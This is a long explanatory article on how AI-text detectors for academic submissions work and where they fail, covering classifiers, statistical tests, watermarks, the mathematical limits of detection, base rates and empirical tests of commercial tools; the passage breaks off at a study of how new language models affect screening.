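# Detecting AI-generated text in academic submissions: detectors, file formats and the response of publishers

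## What a detector is asked to decide, and how it works

An AI-text detector scores how likely it is that a large language model (LLM) wrote a given text, using only the text itself. An LLM is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT, that generates text by predicting likely next words. The first detectors predate ChatGPT, but scholarly publishers had little use for them until late 2022, when ChatGPT gave researchers a program that could draft a passable academic paragraph.

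AI has made papers easier to draft but no easier to check, which is a problem for journals and conferences. The organisers of a track for argumentative "position papers" at NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, complained that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers to verify it. Many venues have therefore written rules about AI use, and enforcing them requires some way to tell who broke them.

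### Who checks a paper, and what they receive

A paper starts as a source file, the file its author edits. In mathematics, physics and computer science this is usually TeX (or its common variety LaTeX), which is plain text with typesetting commands mixed in. Most other fields use Word. Either can produce a PDF, which fixes the look of the page and stores characters by their position on it, so a program has to reconstruct their order to recover the text. This step, called text extraction, can go wrong. The file format also affects detection. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector that worked from the LaTeX source of mathematical proofs beat one that worked from text extracted from the PDF.

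Many authors first send their work to a preprint server, a site that posts papers after light moderation and before peer review. The best known is arXiv, whose *Submission Guidelines* rule out PDFs made from TeX and require the source instead. A volunteer moderator with expertise in the field checks the paper. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators*, the moderator glances at its subject area and scholarly character, and the paper goes online if nothing looks wrong. Data & Society, a research institute, describes the check as one quick look for signs that an author does not know the field's literature. This works best when an author's ignorance is obvious from the text, but an LLM is good at writing text that looks informed.

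Computer science conferences mostly take PDFs. Their chairs can reject a paper without full peer review (a desk rejection), and otherwise several reviewers read it. At journals, an editor looks at the submission first, and the accepted file formats vary. The journal submission system Research Exchange takes Word, LaTeX with a compiled PDF, or a PDF alone, depending on the journal, according to Atypon's *Which file types does Research Exchange support?* Some editors also run submissions through iThenticate, a Turnitin screening product better known for finding copied passages. Its AI report accepts Word, PDF and plain-text files but not TeX, according to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report*, so a TeX paper normally reaches it as a PDF.

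Nobody who handles a submission sees the author write it, so a checker usually has only the text and the author's own statement about AI use.

### Degrees of AI use

Researchers can use an LLM for anything from correcting spelling to writing a whole paper, and venues differ in which uses they forbid. The NeurIPS position track allowed AI in the research behind a paper, but in the writing only for copy-editing and similarly peripheral changes. The conference's main programme had a different policy. To apply their rule, the track's chairs listed a dozen or so uses and sorted them by whether they broke it. They also used Pangram, a commercial detector whose four-label scale doesn't match theirs. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) defines the four labels by what the AI did to the text.

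| What the LLM does | NeurIPS position track | Pangram's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes spelling and grammar | Allowed | Lightly AI-assisted |
| Smooths awkward phrasing | Allowed | Lightly AI-assisted |
| Translates the text | Borderline | Lightly AI-assisted |
| Restructures the text, keeping its ideas | Borderline | Moderately AI-assisted |
| Writes a passage from a one-sentence plan | Forbidden | Fully AI-generated |
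| Writes a passage that a human then lightly edits | Forbidden | Fully AI-generated |

(Pangram's fourth label, human-written, also covers texts with extremely minor AI help.)

Translated papers are hard to classify. Suppose a researcher writes a paper in Korean and has an LLM translate it into English. The claims and arguments are all the researcher's, but the LLM chose almost all of the English words. The NeurIPS chairs would call this borderline, and Pangram would call it light assistance. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) collects definitions from the research literature, and under one of them the paper is plainly machine-generated, because that definition covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". Geng and Poibeau find no consistent definition in the field. They add that detectors actually target a narrow subset of LLM output,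 roughly the text produced by the most common and direct prompts, and they conclude that a detector's result should serve as a reference and never decide a case.

The definition also affects how accurate a detector appears. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on public benchmarks that count human text as AI prose if an LLM has edited it even lightly. In one of those benchmarks, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only after a certain amount of editing, so its result on such a text would be counted as an error even if the detector worked as its makers intended. Desai and colleagues therefore excluded Pangram's results on LLM-edited human text from the comparison.

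Pangram distinguishes text in which human and AI passages alternate, with boundaries that could be marked, from text in which an LLM has reworked a human's sentences. In the second kind, it is impossible even in principle to say which words are the human's and which are the LLM's.

Desai and colleagues separate the question of who produced a document's ideas (its claims, events and organisation) from the question of who wrote its prose. Most detectors assess only the prose. *An analysis of AI-generated content*, a study of submissions to a research workshop, points out that Pangram measures writing style, and its score gives no direct information about AI use elsewhere in the research. Pangram is unlikely to flag a paper whose author let an LLM choose the question and design the experiments but wrote the text unaided, though it might flag the Korean researcher's paper.

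### Three kinds of detection

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, sort detectors into three families: trained classifiers, statistical tests and watermarks.

A classifier learns from examples, much as a spam filter does. Its developer gathers a large body of human writing, prompts LLMs to produce counterparts, and trains a model to separate the two piles. The human pile has to be clean, so Zhou and colleagues kept only texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pangram is a classifier of this kind, itself built on a language model, and Turnitin's detector is another. The method works without any access to the LLM that may have written the text. It depends instead on the training examples. Ambuj Tewari, a statistician at the University of Michigan, writes in The Scientist that accuracy drops when a text differs much from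 the training corpus, and that new LLMs quickly make the corpus out of date. Turnitin updated its English detector in October 2026, and its published list of the LLMs it can detect stops at models released that March. (A classifier may still catch newer ones, to the extent that they write like their predecessors.)

Statistical tests need no pile of examples. They run the text through a language model and measure how predictable each word was, on the theory that LLMs choose predictable words more consistently than people do. Predictability alone is a poor guide, though, because some places in a sentence leave anyone little choice. Fast-DetectGPT, a well-known test that Zhou and colleagues analyse, corrects for this by comparing each word with what the model would itself have written in the same place:

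$$S(X)=\frac{\sum_t \log q(X_t\mid X_{<t})-\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(\tilde X_t\mid X_{<t})\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}\left[\log q(\tilde X_t\mid X_{<t})\right]}}$$

Here $X_t$ is the word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) at position $t$, $q$ is the probability the model gives it based on the preceding text, and $\tilde X_t$ is a word drawn at random from the model's predictions for that position. The top line is the gap between the actual text and the model's typical choices, and the bottom line puts the result on a common scale.

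If a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at some position in a text, the average log-probability of its own choices there is about −0.33. The likely word has a log-probability of −0.11, which is 0.22 above that average, and the unlikely word has −2.30, which is nearly 2 below it. So in a predictable place, an expected word counts slightly towards "machine" and an odd one counts heavily towards "human". The test adds up these differences over the whole text.

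Zhou and colleagues prove that human text cannot score higher on average than a model's own output if the tester uses the model that wrote the text and that model always picks its most probable next word. For the looser settings people use in practice, the claim rests on experiments, which tend to support it. *AEyeDE* (2026) describes another test, Binoculars, which divides how surprising a text is to one model by a measure that involves a second model. All these tests need the right model's probabilities, which companies rarely publish for their best systems. An editor with a suspicious manuscript also doesn't know which model's probabilities to ask for.

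The third method is watermarking, in which the LLM's provider uses a secret key to build a statistical pattern into the model's word choices. Someone with the key can later compute how improbable the pattern would be in unmarked text. This is a proper statistical test, which the other two methods mostly lack. But it detects only text from providers that use watermarks, and only people given the key can run it. A text without a watermark may come from a person or from an LLM that doesn't use one.

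A newer option is to use a general-purpose LLM as the classifier, relying on its general training. Desai and colleagues asked such LLMs whether a human or an AI had written each document, without giving them tools or reference texts. On 36,427 documents, the best LLM matched Pangram 4.1. One of the paper's authors works for the company that makes Pangram.

### One paper through a detector

The score that an editor or a conference chair sees comes from several steps, each with its own choices. Suppose a 6,000-word paper goes through Pangram the way NeurIPS used it in 2026.

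First, software extracts the text from the PDF, which can include page headers, equations and the reference list as well as the prose. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, warn that reference sections and dense mathematics are more prone to false alarms, and recommend raw text or Word files over PDFs where there is a choice. Turnitin's software drops lists, references, tables and formulas and scores only sentences of prose.

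Next the detector cuts the text into windows, by default of about 250 to 350 words. Our paper yields roughly twenty. (The real procedure is less tidy: as Emi and colleagues describe it, Pangram starts with overlapping windows and then cuts finer ones wherever the verdict is uncertain or flips.)

The classifier then gives each window a score between 0 and 1. NeurIPS describes this score as the probability that the window contains AI-generated text. The documentation from Pangram, the classifier's maker, describes it as the level of AI involvement, with 0 for none and 1 for fully AI-generated. By Pangram's definition, a score of 0.6 means that the window is moderately AI-assisted, not that it has a 60% chance of containing AI-generated text.

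The detector's user then applies a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as AI-written. NeurIPS used 0.75, the point where Pangram's "AI" band begins. The chairs' software calculates the percentage of a paper's windows that score above the threshold. If eighteen of the twenty windows exceed 0.75, the paper's score is 90%.

Here, "90% AI" means that nine in ten windows crossed the threshold. The calculation doesn't give the probability that an LLM wrote the paper. The score also doesn't mean that an LLM wrote 90% of the words, because a window counts as a whole even if a person wrote part of it. This is why NeurIPS cautions that a score of 100% shows substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, not that all the text is AI-generated, and why its chairs also tried shorter windows. A small difference in window scores can also change a paper's result from 0% to 100%, as happens if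 all its windows score 0.76 instead of 0.74.

The same paper can get a different percentage under a different counting rule. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a study of published books, also used Pangram 3.3 but counted every window labelled anything other than human-written. A paper of twenty windows, each scoring 0.6, would get 0% under the NeurIPS rule and 100% under the book study's rule.

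Other companies' percentages measure different things. Turnitin reports the share of evaluated sentences above its threshold, and shows no figure between 1% and 19% because false alarms are more common in that range. GPTZero, another widely used detector, reports its confidence in a verdict on the entire document. In an example from GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results*, a human article polished by ChatGPT came back as 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. These figures are the detector's confidence in each verdict, not shares of the text. Pangram's own guide, *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), can add to the confusion by telling readers that 30% on a ten-page paper likely means about three pages of LLM-like text. That is a fair rule of thumb only when the AI passages are in blocks rather than scattered through the paper.

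### Error rates

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-written. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of AI-written texts that it labels as human-written. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate, and commercial detectors tend to accept more misses to avoid false positives. Turnitin aims to keep its false positive rate under 1%, and accepts that a document it scores at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. Zhou and colleagues let users of their detector set the false positive rate directly. The default is 5%, or one human-written text in twenty, which is far too high to justify accusing anyone.

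Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 had a false positive rate of 0.02% on 62,971 pieces of English academic writing, or about thirteen pieces. Its miss rate on 48,443 AI-written academic texts rounded to zero. These rates apply only to the kind of text tested. On poetry, the same detector's false positive rate was 0.49%, about twenty-five times higher.

It also matters whether the false positive rate is measured per window or per paper. One wrongly flagged window adds only five percentage points to the score of a twenty-window paper, so a venue that acts only on very high percentages has some protection against stray errors. It has much less protection against errors on an author whose ordinary style resembles an LLM's, because many windows in the same paper are then likely to be wrongly flagged.

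The third quantity, the base rate, is the share of examined texts that are AI-written. It depends on the submissions, not the detector, and the lower it is, the larger the share of flagged papers that are false alarms.

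## What a finished text can prove: the mathematical limits

Better training can remove some of a detector's mistakes, but others are unavoidable because human and machine writing overlap. If a researcher and an LLM could both have written the same abstract, the text alone cannot prove which of them did. How often this happens depends on the size of the overlap, which statisticians measure with the total variation distance (TV).

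### Total variation distance and the best possible detector

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) treats human and AI writing as two probability distributions over all possible texts. The total variation distance (TV) between them is half the sum, over all texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities.

Suppose an abstract could open in only three ways. Human authors choose "We show" 50% of the time, "This paper" 30% and "Recent advances" 20%. An LLM chooses them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, and the total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.2. A TV of 0 would mean that the two distributions were identical, and a TV of 1 would mean that they had no text in common.

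The best simple rule here is to flag every abstract that opens with "Recent advances". It catches 40% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. The gap between those rates is 20 points, the same as the TV, and no other rule can widen it. (TV is also the largest gap in probability that the two lotteries show for any set of texts, and the texts that a detector flags are one such set.)

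Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The best possible detector for the three openings has an AUROC of 0.63.

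Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a ceiling on AUROC that applies to every detector:

$$\text{AUROC}\le \frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

The formula above follows from the fact that, at any threshold, the share of AI texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most the TV. Suppose the false positive rate is plotted along the bottom of a graph and the share of AI texts caught up the side. As the threshold falls, both rise from 0 to 1 and trace a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The highest curve possible under this limit starts at a height equal to the TV, climbs at 45 degrees and goes flat when it reaches 1. The area above it is a triangle whose two short sides each have length 1 − TV, so the area under it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula.

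For a TV of 0.2 the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch if it flags 1% of human texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The right-hand column matters more to a journal. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 may still miss half of the AI-written papers if it is set to flag only 1% of the human-written ones. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89, which means the two kinds of writing can hardly overlap.

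### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object that it treats the evidence as a single draw. A checker with several texts from one source can pool them, and the TV between pooled batches approaches 1 as the batches grow. In the example with three openings, the best detector's AUROC rises from 0.63 on one abstract to about 0.94 on twenty independent abstracts from the same source. A single abstract that opens with "Recent advances" is weak evidence, but eight such openings in twenty abstracts is twice what a human author would typically produce.

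If the TV for a single sample is δ, the number of samples needed for an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

so halving the distance quadruples the number of samples. As long as the distance isn't exactly zero, some number is enough. Chakraborty and colleagues checked this on news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and machine-written counterparts. When a simple classifier judged two independent passages at a time instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73% to 97%. Ready-made detectors improved from around 50% to around 90% as passages got longer. The newest LLM they used was Llama 2, from 2023.

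A 6,000-word paper gives a detector about twenty windows, but they aren't independent, because they share an author, a topic and perhaps a prompt. If the phrasing of the introduction happens to resemble an LLM's, the discussion probably resembles it too, so it adds less evidence than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to passages that depend on one another, and found that the stronger the dependence, the more text a checker needs. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a checker often can't get more samples, since a teacher can hardly ask a student to write the same assignment several times.

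Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. Extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but it drives the error towards zero only if human and machine writing keep differing as the text goes on. The optimistic case fits a social media account with hundreds of posts, which is Chakraborty and colleagues' own example, better than it fits a lone manuscript. (A whole conference's submissions are a very large sample, but they help only with estimating how much AI text the collection contains.)

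### Are the two distributions actually close?

The bound is a theorem about any two distributions, and it limits detection only if they are close. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that LLMs are getting closer to human writing as they improve, and they support this with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks on an artificial language, and the larger networks matched it more closely. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, and found that the distance shrank as the model grew. They sorted all the word pieces into five groups to make this calculation feasible.

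This is weak evidence about today's LLMs. Sorting words into five groups can hide differences but can't create them, so the real distances were at least as large as the estimates. GPT-2 also learned only to continue web text, while modern chatbots are trained further to answer helpfully, which can give them a recognisable manner even as their writing improves.

The inequality behind the bound also lets us infer a minimum TV from a detector's accuracy. If Pangram's own figures for academic writing are right (almost no misses, and 0.02% of human texts flagged), the TV between its two test collections must be close to 1, and the theorem barely limits detectors. That conclusion covers only AI text like that in the test. Schnell stresses that there is no single AI distribution, because output changes with the model, the prompt and later revision. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*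 (2026) proves that enough editing can make machine text follow exactly the same distribution as some human source, and then no test can tell them apart.

There is no single human distribution either. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, starts from the fact that a university marking an essay doesn't know how that particular student writes. Some students may write much more like an LLM than others do. If a fraction π of them write within a distance δ of AI output, then a detector that catches a share β of AI texts must have an average false positive rate of at least

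$$\pi\,(\beta-\delta)$$

To use invented but plausible numbers, if 10% of innocent students write within 0.05 of AI output in total variation distance, any detector that catches 80% of AI text would flag at least 7.5% of innocent students. A better detector can't fix this, because those students' writing itself overlaps with AI output.

A university may set a stricter requirement, that no student face more than a 1% risk of a false flag. If even one student's style is at a distance of 0.05 from the LLM's, the detector can then catch at most 6% of AI essays.

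Garland's inequality can also be used in reverse, to limit how many human writers could resemble the LLM given a detector's error rates. If a detector catches nearly all AI text and still flags only 0.02% of human texts, then at most about one in 5,000 of the tested human texts can come from writers that close to the LLM. So either such writers are rare among academic authors, or Pangram's sample contained few of them. Garland puts the overlap at diverse universities between 5% and 20%, but infers this partly from the errors of detectors that researchers tested in 2023. Those errors may be due more to weak detectors than to how the students write, and Garland concedes that a classifier's failure to separate two groups doesn't prove that they are close.

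### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions and uses a detector that catches 90% of AI-written papers and flags 1% of human ones. If 10% of the submissions are AI-written, the detector flags 900 of those 1,000 papers and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about one in eleven of the 990 flags is wrong. If only 1% are AI-written, the same detector flags 90 AI papers and 99 human ones, so more than half of the 189 flags are wrong.

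| AI-written share | False positive rate | AI papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 900 | about 2 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 90 | about 2 | 2% |

A low base rate of AI-generated text is a strong objection to a detector with a 1% false positive rate, but a weak one if the rate is really 0.02%. Much of the dispute over detectors is therefore about whether the 0.02% rate, which Pangram measured on its own collection, holds for the submissions being checked. If the false positive rate is actually 1% in a small field where few authors use LLMs, the second row describes that field, whatever the average rate is.

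Base rates also affect what a detector's percentage score means. If a detector is calibrated on a collection that is half human-written and half AI-written, a text it scores as "98% AI" is 49 times as likely to be AI-written as human-written in that collection. If only 1% of submissions are AI-written, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 33%, and if 10% are, to about 84%.

No detector score can make it certain that AI wrote an essay. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, certainty would require that no human could have written the essay. Schnell calls that an "audacious claim" to make about ordinary prose. A score can still be strong evidence, and other facts about a paper, such as nonexistent references, can raise the probability before anyone runs a detector.

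### Guaranteed error rates

Several papers from 2026 try to replace a measured error rate with a guaranteed one. In the basic method, Zhou and colleagues run their detector on a large set of human texts and check where a new manuscript's score would rank among the human scores. If four of 999 human texts score higher, the manuscript's p-value (the chance that a human text would score at least this high) is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.5%, and a tool set to the 1% level flags it. If the author wrote the manuscript, and it resembles the 999 texts in kind, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, so about one such manuscript in a hundred gets flagged.

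Zhou and colleagues prove that this works as the number of human texts grows without limit. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), whose detector uses an LLM's internal representations of a text, gives a version of this result that holds with high probability for a finite number of human texts.

The guarantee covers only false positives, so it would hold even for a detector that caught very little AI-written text. Zhou and colleagues' detector, set to a 1% false positive rate, caught 93% of AI-written academic texts in their own data. On RAID, a public benchmark of texts from other sources, its false positive rate was 0.7%, still near the target, but it caught only 45% of the texts written by GPT-4.

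It also assumes that the new text comes from the same population as the calibration texts. Zhou and colleagues found that scores vary a lot between kinds of human writing, so their tool keeps separate thresholds for eight categories and asks the user to choose one. If the user doesn't, it uses the most cautious threshold. Their academic category consists of arXiv abstracts and medical research papers. A history article or a translated engineering manuscript is unlike both, so the promised 1% is not guaranteed for such a text.

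*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors on ten kinds of text missing from their training data. A detector that still looked strong by AUROC labelled most of the human texts as machine-written at a usable threshold. AUROC doesn't measure this kind of error because it depends only on how texts rank against one another. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. *Steer-to-Detect* includes bounds on both error rates when the texts differ from the calibration set, but these bounds help only users who have some idea how different the texts are.

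One remedy is to check each kind of text separately. *NormDetect* (2026), a detector for websites, has a target false positive rate of 0.1% over all human text. It also requires that the upper end of a 95% confidence bound on the false positive rate not exceed 1% in any section of a site, such as news or recipes. Even a detector with no false positives in a section needs about 300 human texts there to pass. Supporting a rate of 0.02% with the same confidence would take about 15,000 human texts without an error, and few academic subfields have that many papers that predate ChatGPT and still resemble today's submissions.

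*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) gives a different guarantee, for a batch of texts. The method picks out human texts and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of AI-generated texts among those it picks out. The base-rate problem concerns human texts wrongly flagged as AI-generated, which this guarantee does not cover.

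The method has an LLM rewrite each text. If an LLM wrote the original, the original and the rewrite should be statistically interchangeable, so a score that compares them is equally likely to favour either. A human original should differ from its rewrite in a consistent direction. The number of texts that score strongly in the opposite direction therefore gives an estimate of how many AI texts score strongly in the human direction by chance, and the method sets its threshold accordingly. The resulting guarantee limits how many AI texts the method certifies as human, but not how many human-written texts it fails to certify. The guarantee also depends on the symmetry between an AI text and its rewrite, which the paper describes as approximate.

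### Text watermarks

A watermark avoids much of this trouble because the provider deliberately changes the distribution of the LLM's output. In the widely studied scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, as Sadasivan and colleagues describe it, a secret rule uses the preceding word to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the LLM favours green words. Readers don't notice this, but someone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green words.

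If the green list always holds a quarter of the vocabulary, a 400-word text by a person should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about nine. The usual test flags a text at four standard deviations above the average, here about 135 green words, and chance alone produces that many in only a few texts per 100,000. In one test on news articles, the scheme detected 99.8% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

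This false positive rate doesn't depend on who the human author is, because the rule has nothing to do with style. A novelist and a chemist writing in a second language face the same tiny risk. The detector needs no calibration set of human writing, and Garland's problem of students who happen to write like an LLM doesn't arise. The guarantee covers only chance matches, though, and Sadasivan and colleagues showed that people can forge a watermark in text that no LLM wrote.

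The test needs the provider's cooperation because it relies on information the provider holds, an issue that also came up in the argument over the TV bound. Computers pick words using pseudorandom numbers, which look random but are determined by a starting value. Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected that this makes an LLM's output almost perfectly distinguishable from human text in theory, whatever the bound implies. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that no practical detector could exploit the difference without knowing the starting value. A watermark gives the provider similar knowledge, which Zhou and colleagues note that providers often keep private.

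Sadasivan and colleagues argue that every major LLM would have to carry a watermark, so cooperation from one company isn't enough. Geng and Poibeau point out that editing also weakens the watermark, so its absence does little to show that a text didn't come from a particular LLM, even if the provider uses watermarks.

A provider could instead store everything its LLM writes and search the store for matches. Sadasivan and colleagues worry about what this would mean for the privacy of users' conversations. The method could also wrongly implicate an author who wrote a paragraph unaided and then asked the LLM to reword it, because the original would match the stored copy even if the author never used the new wording.

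### Style and authorship

Even a perfect watermark detector would only show where the words came from. The Korean researcher's translated paper would carry the watermark throughout, as would a study the LLM had invented. Most papers have several authors, and neither a score nor a watermark can show which of them used the LLM or whether the others knew.

Schnell separates claims that people tend to conflate when a detector flags a text. A detector score is evidence that the text resembles LLM output. Before imposing a penalty, a venue has to conclude that an LLM produced the text, that this particular author used it, and that the use broke the venue's rules. Each of these conclusions needs evidence beyond the score.

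Schnell's own article is a good test case because no single label describes how it was written. He began it in September 2026 by asking GPT-5.6 Pro a question, and the model proposed structures and titles, suggested literature and drafted some passages. Schnell rewrote most sections, rejected claims he judged wrong, corrected the mathematics and had an LLM polish parts of the result. He takes full responsibility for the article. He can report this history only because he took part in it.

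Editors can seek evidence beyond the text. Schnell compares detection with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator can follow up a strange answer, whereas a detector has only the finished essay. Garland recommends drafts, oral defences and comparison with a student's earlier work. An editor who doubts a proof could ask the author why one assumption is necessary, or what happens without it. The answer shows whether the author understands the work, which may be what the editor cares about most, but it doesn't prove who wrote the sentences. It can also mislead, because a nervous author or one who speaks little English may explain a sound paper badly.

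## Tests on texts wholly human or wholly AI

Theory limits how well any detector could do, but only experiments can show how well real detectors do. Researchers usually collect texts that must be human because they predate ChatGPT, have LLMs write counterparts, run both sets through a detector and count the errors. In the tests below, an LLM did all the writing in the AI texts, though in several tests it took the content from a human paper.

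The first results were poor. In a 2023 test reported in Plagiarism Today's *Additional Challenges to Detecting AI Writing* (2023), GPTZero wrongly flagged three human papers and missed four of eighteen AI-written ones, while another tool caught no AI text. Detectors and LLMs have both changed a great deal since then, and newer tests disagree much more about how well detectors work.

### How far detectors differ

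Seth Layton, Bernardo Medeiros, Kevin Butler and Patrick Traynor of the University of Florida collected about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT existed. They had LLMs write a clone of each paper and ran both sets through the five most popular commercial detectors. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) reports false positive rates from 0.05% to 68.6% and miss rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. Traynor concluded that "we really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions", and the researchers' institute, FICS Research, called the detectors "unreliable" in *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026).

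These ranges don't show which false positive rate goes with which miss rate. A detector that flags almost nothing will have a tiny false positive rate and miss nearly all AI text, so the 0.05% and the 99.6% could belong to the same useless tool. The 0.05% could also belong to the tool that missed only 0.3%, which would make it excellent. In its announcement, the university doesn't match the figures to detectors and describes the five only as popular. It does report that two of them performed well until a small change of prompt sharply weakened them. The study is good evidence that an editor who picks a popular detector without checking may pick a terrible one, but weaker evidence about any particular product.

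*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, with a free classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on the output of GPT-2. The human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020, covering news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, résumés and novels. Four LLMs current in mid-2025 each wrote a counterpart to every passage, keeping its substance and structure but not its wording. The ranges below are across genres and, for AI texts that the detectors missed, also across the four LLMs.

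| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2% |
| Originality.ai | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 31% to 78% | 0.5% to 51% |

Pangram's errors are close to zero here, but the test favored all four detectors. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave the widest gap between the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts flagged, using the same passages they then scored. A journal can't do that because it doesn't know in advance which texts are AI-written. For restaurant reviews, the best threshold for Pangram was about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that some AI-written reviews scored barely above zero and would have passed as human at any ordinary threshold.

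Jabarian and Imas also tried fixed thresholds, and Pangram's errors stayed near zero on medium and long passages, so the tuning doesn't explain the whole result. The choice of texts may also have helped. About half the passages came from pre-2000 novels on Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly out-of-copyright books. Few people today write in the style of Victorian novels, and LLMs do so only when asked. None of the passages was scientific.

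They also proposed comparing detectors more fairly by setting the highest false positive rate a venue will accept, adjusting each detector to meet it, and measuring how much AI text it still catches. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the limit without becoming much worse at catching AI text.

In a much smaller test, detectors gave very different scores to the same articles. The Authors Guild, a professional body for American writers, ran ten of its own articles through several detectors for *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*. One tool scored at least six of them between 71% and 100% AI, including a news roundup from December 2020, while Pangram scored all ten 0%.

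### Tests on academic writing

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, included scientific prose in its 2026 test. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, split evenly between blogs, fiction and arXiv papers, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from prompts of a few words each.

With these basic prompts, Pangram missed none of the 297 AI passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero two. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as AI, while Originality.ai flagged nineteen, sixteen of them fiction. When Epoch AI used a more elaborate prompt, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the AI passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones.

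*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. With the threshold at 0.5, neither detector flagged any of the 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Karr and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash write a new abstract for each paper from its body text. Pangram missed 2.6% of these and GPTZero missed 15.7%.

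They also used GPT-5 Nano, a general-purpose LLM, as a detector, and it flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as AI-generated. The best LLM in Desai and colleagues' study had matched Pangram on a similar task, so an editor who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot could get results ranging from excellent to close to chance, depending on the chatbot.

These samples are too small to show whether the false positive rate is nearer 1% or 0.02%, the question that mattered most in the base-rate calculations. At 95% confidence, zero errors in 306 abstracts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1%. Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a rate as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author and these aren't fully independent.

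Errors can be counted only on human texts old enough to predate LLMs, which is a weakness of every test here. Karr and colleagues also scored 336 original abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them, from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of these authors surely used an LLM, but nobody knows which ones, so the number of mistaken flags is unknown. Tests on papers from 2013 also wouldn't reveal whether researchers who read a lot of LLM prose have begun to write like it.

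### What happens when a new LLM appears

A detector trained on examples can only learn from LLMs that already exist. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how much this matters for journals. They had 23 LLM versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) between 2009 and 2018. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba, with release dates from June 2023 to August 2026. Each LLM first reduced an abstract to a list of points and then expanded the list into a new abstract, so the original content was kept but rewritten in the LLM's prose.

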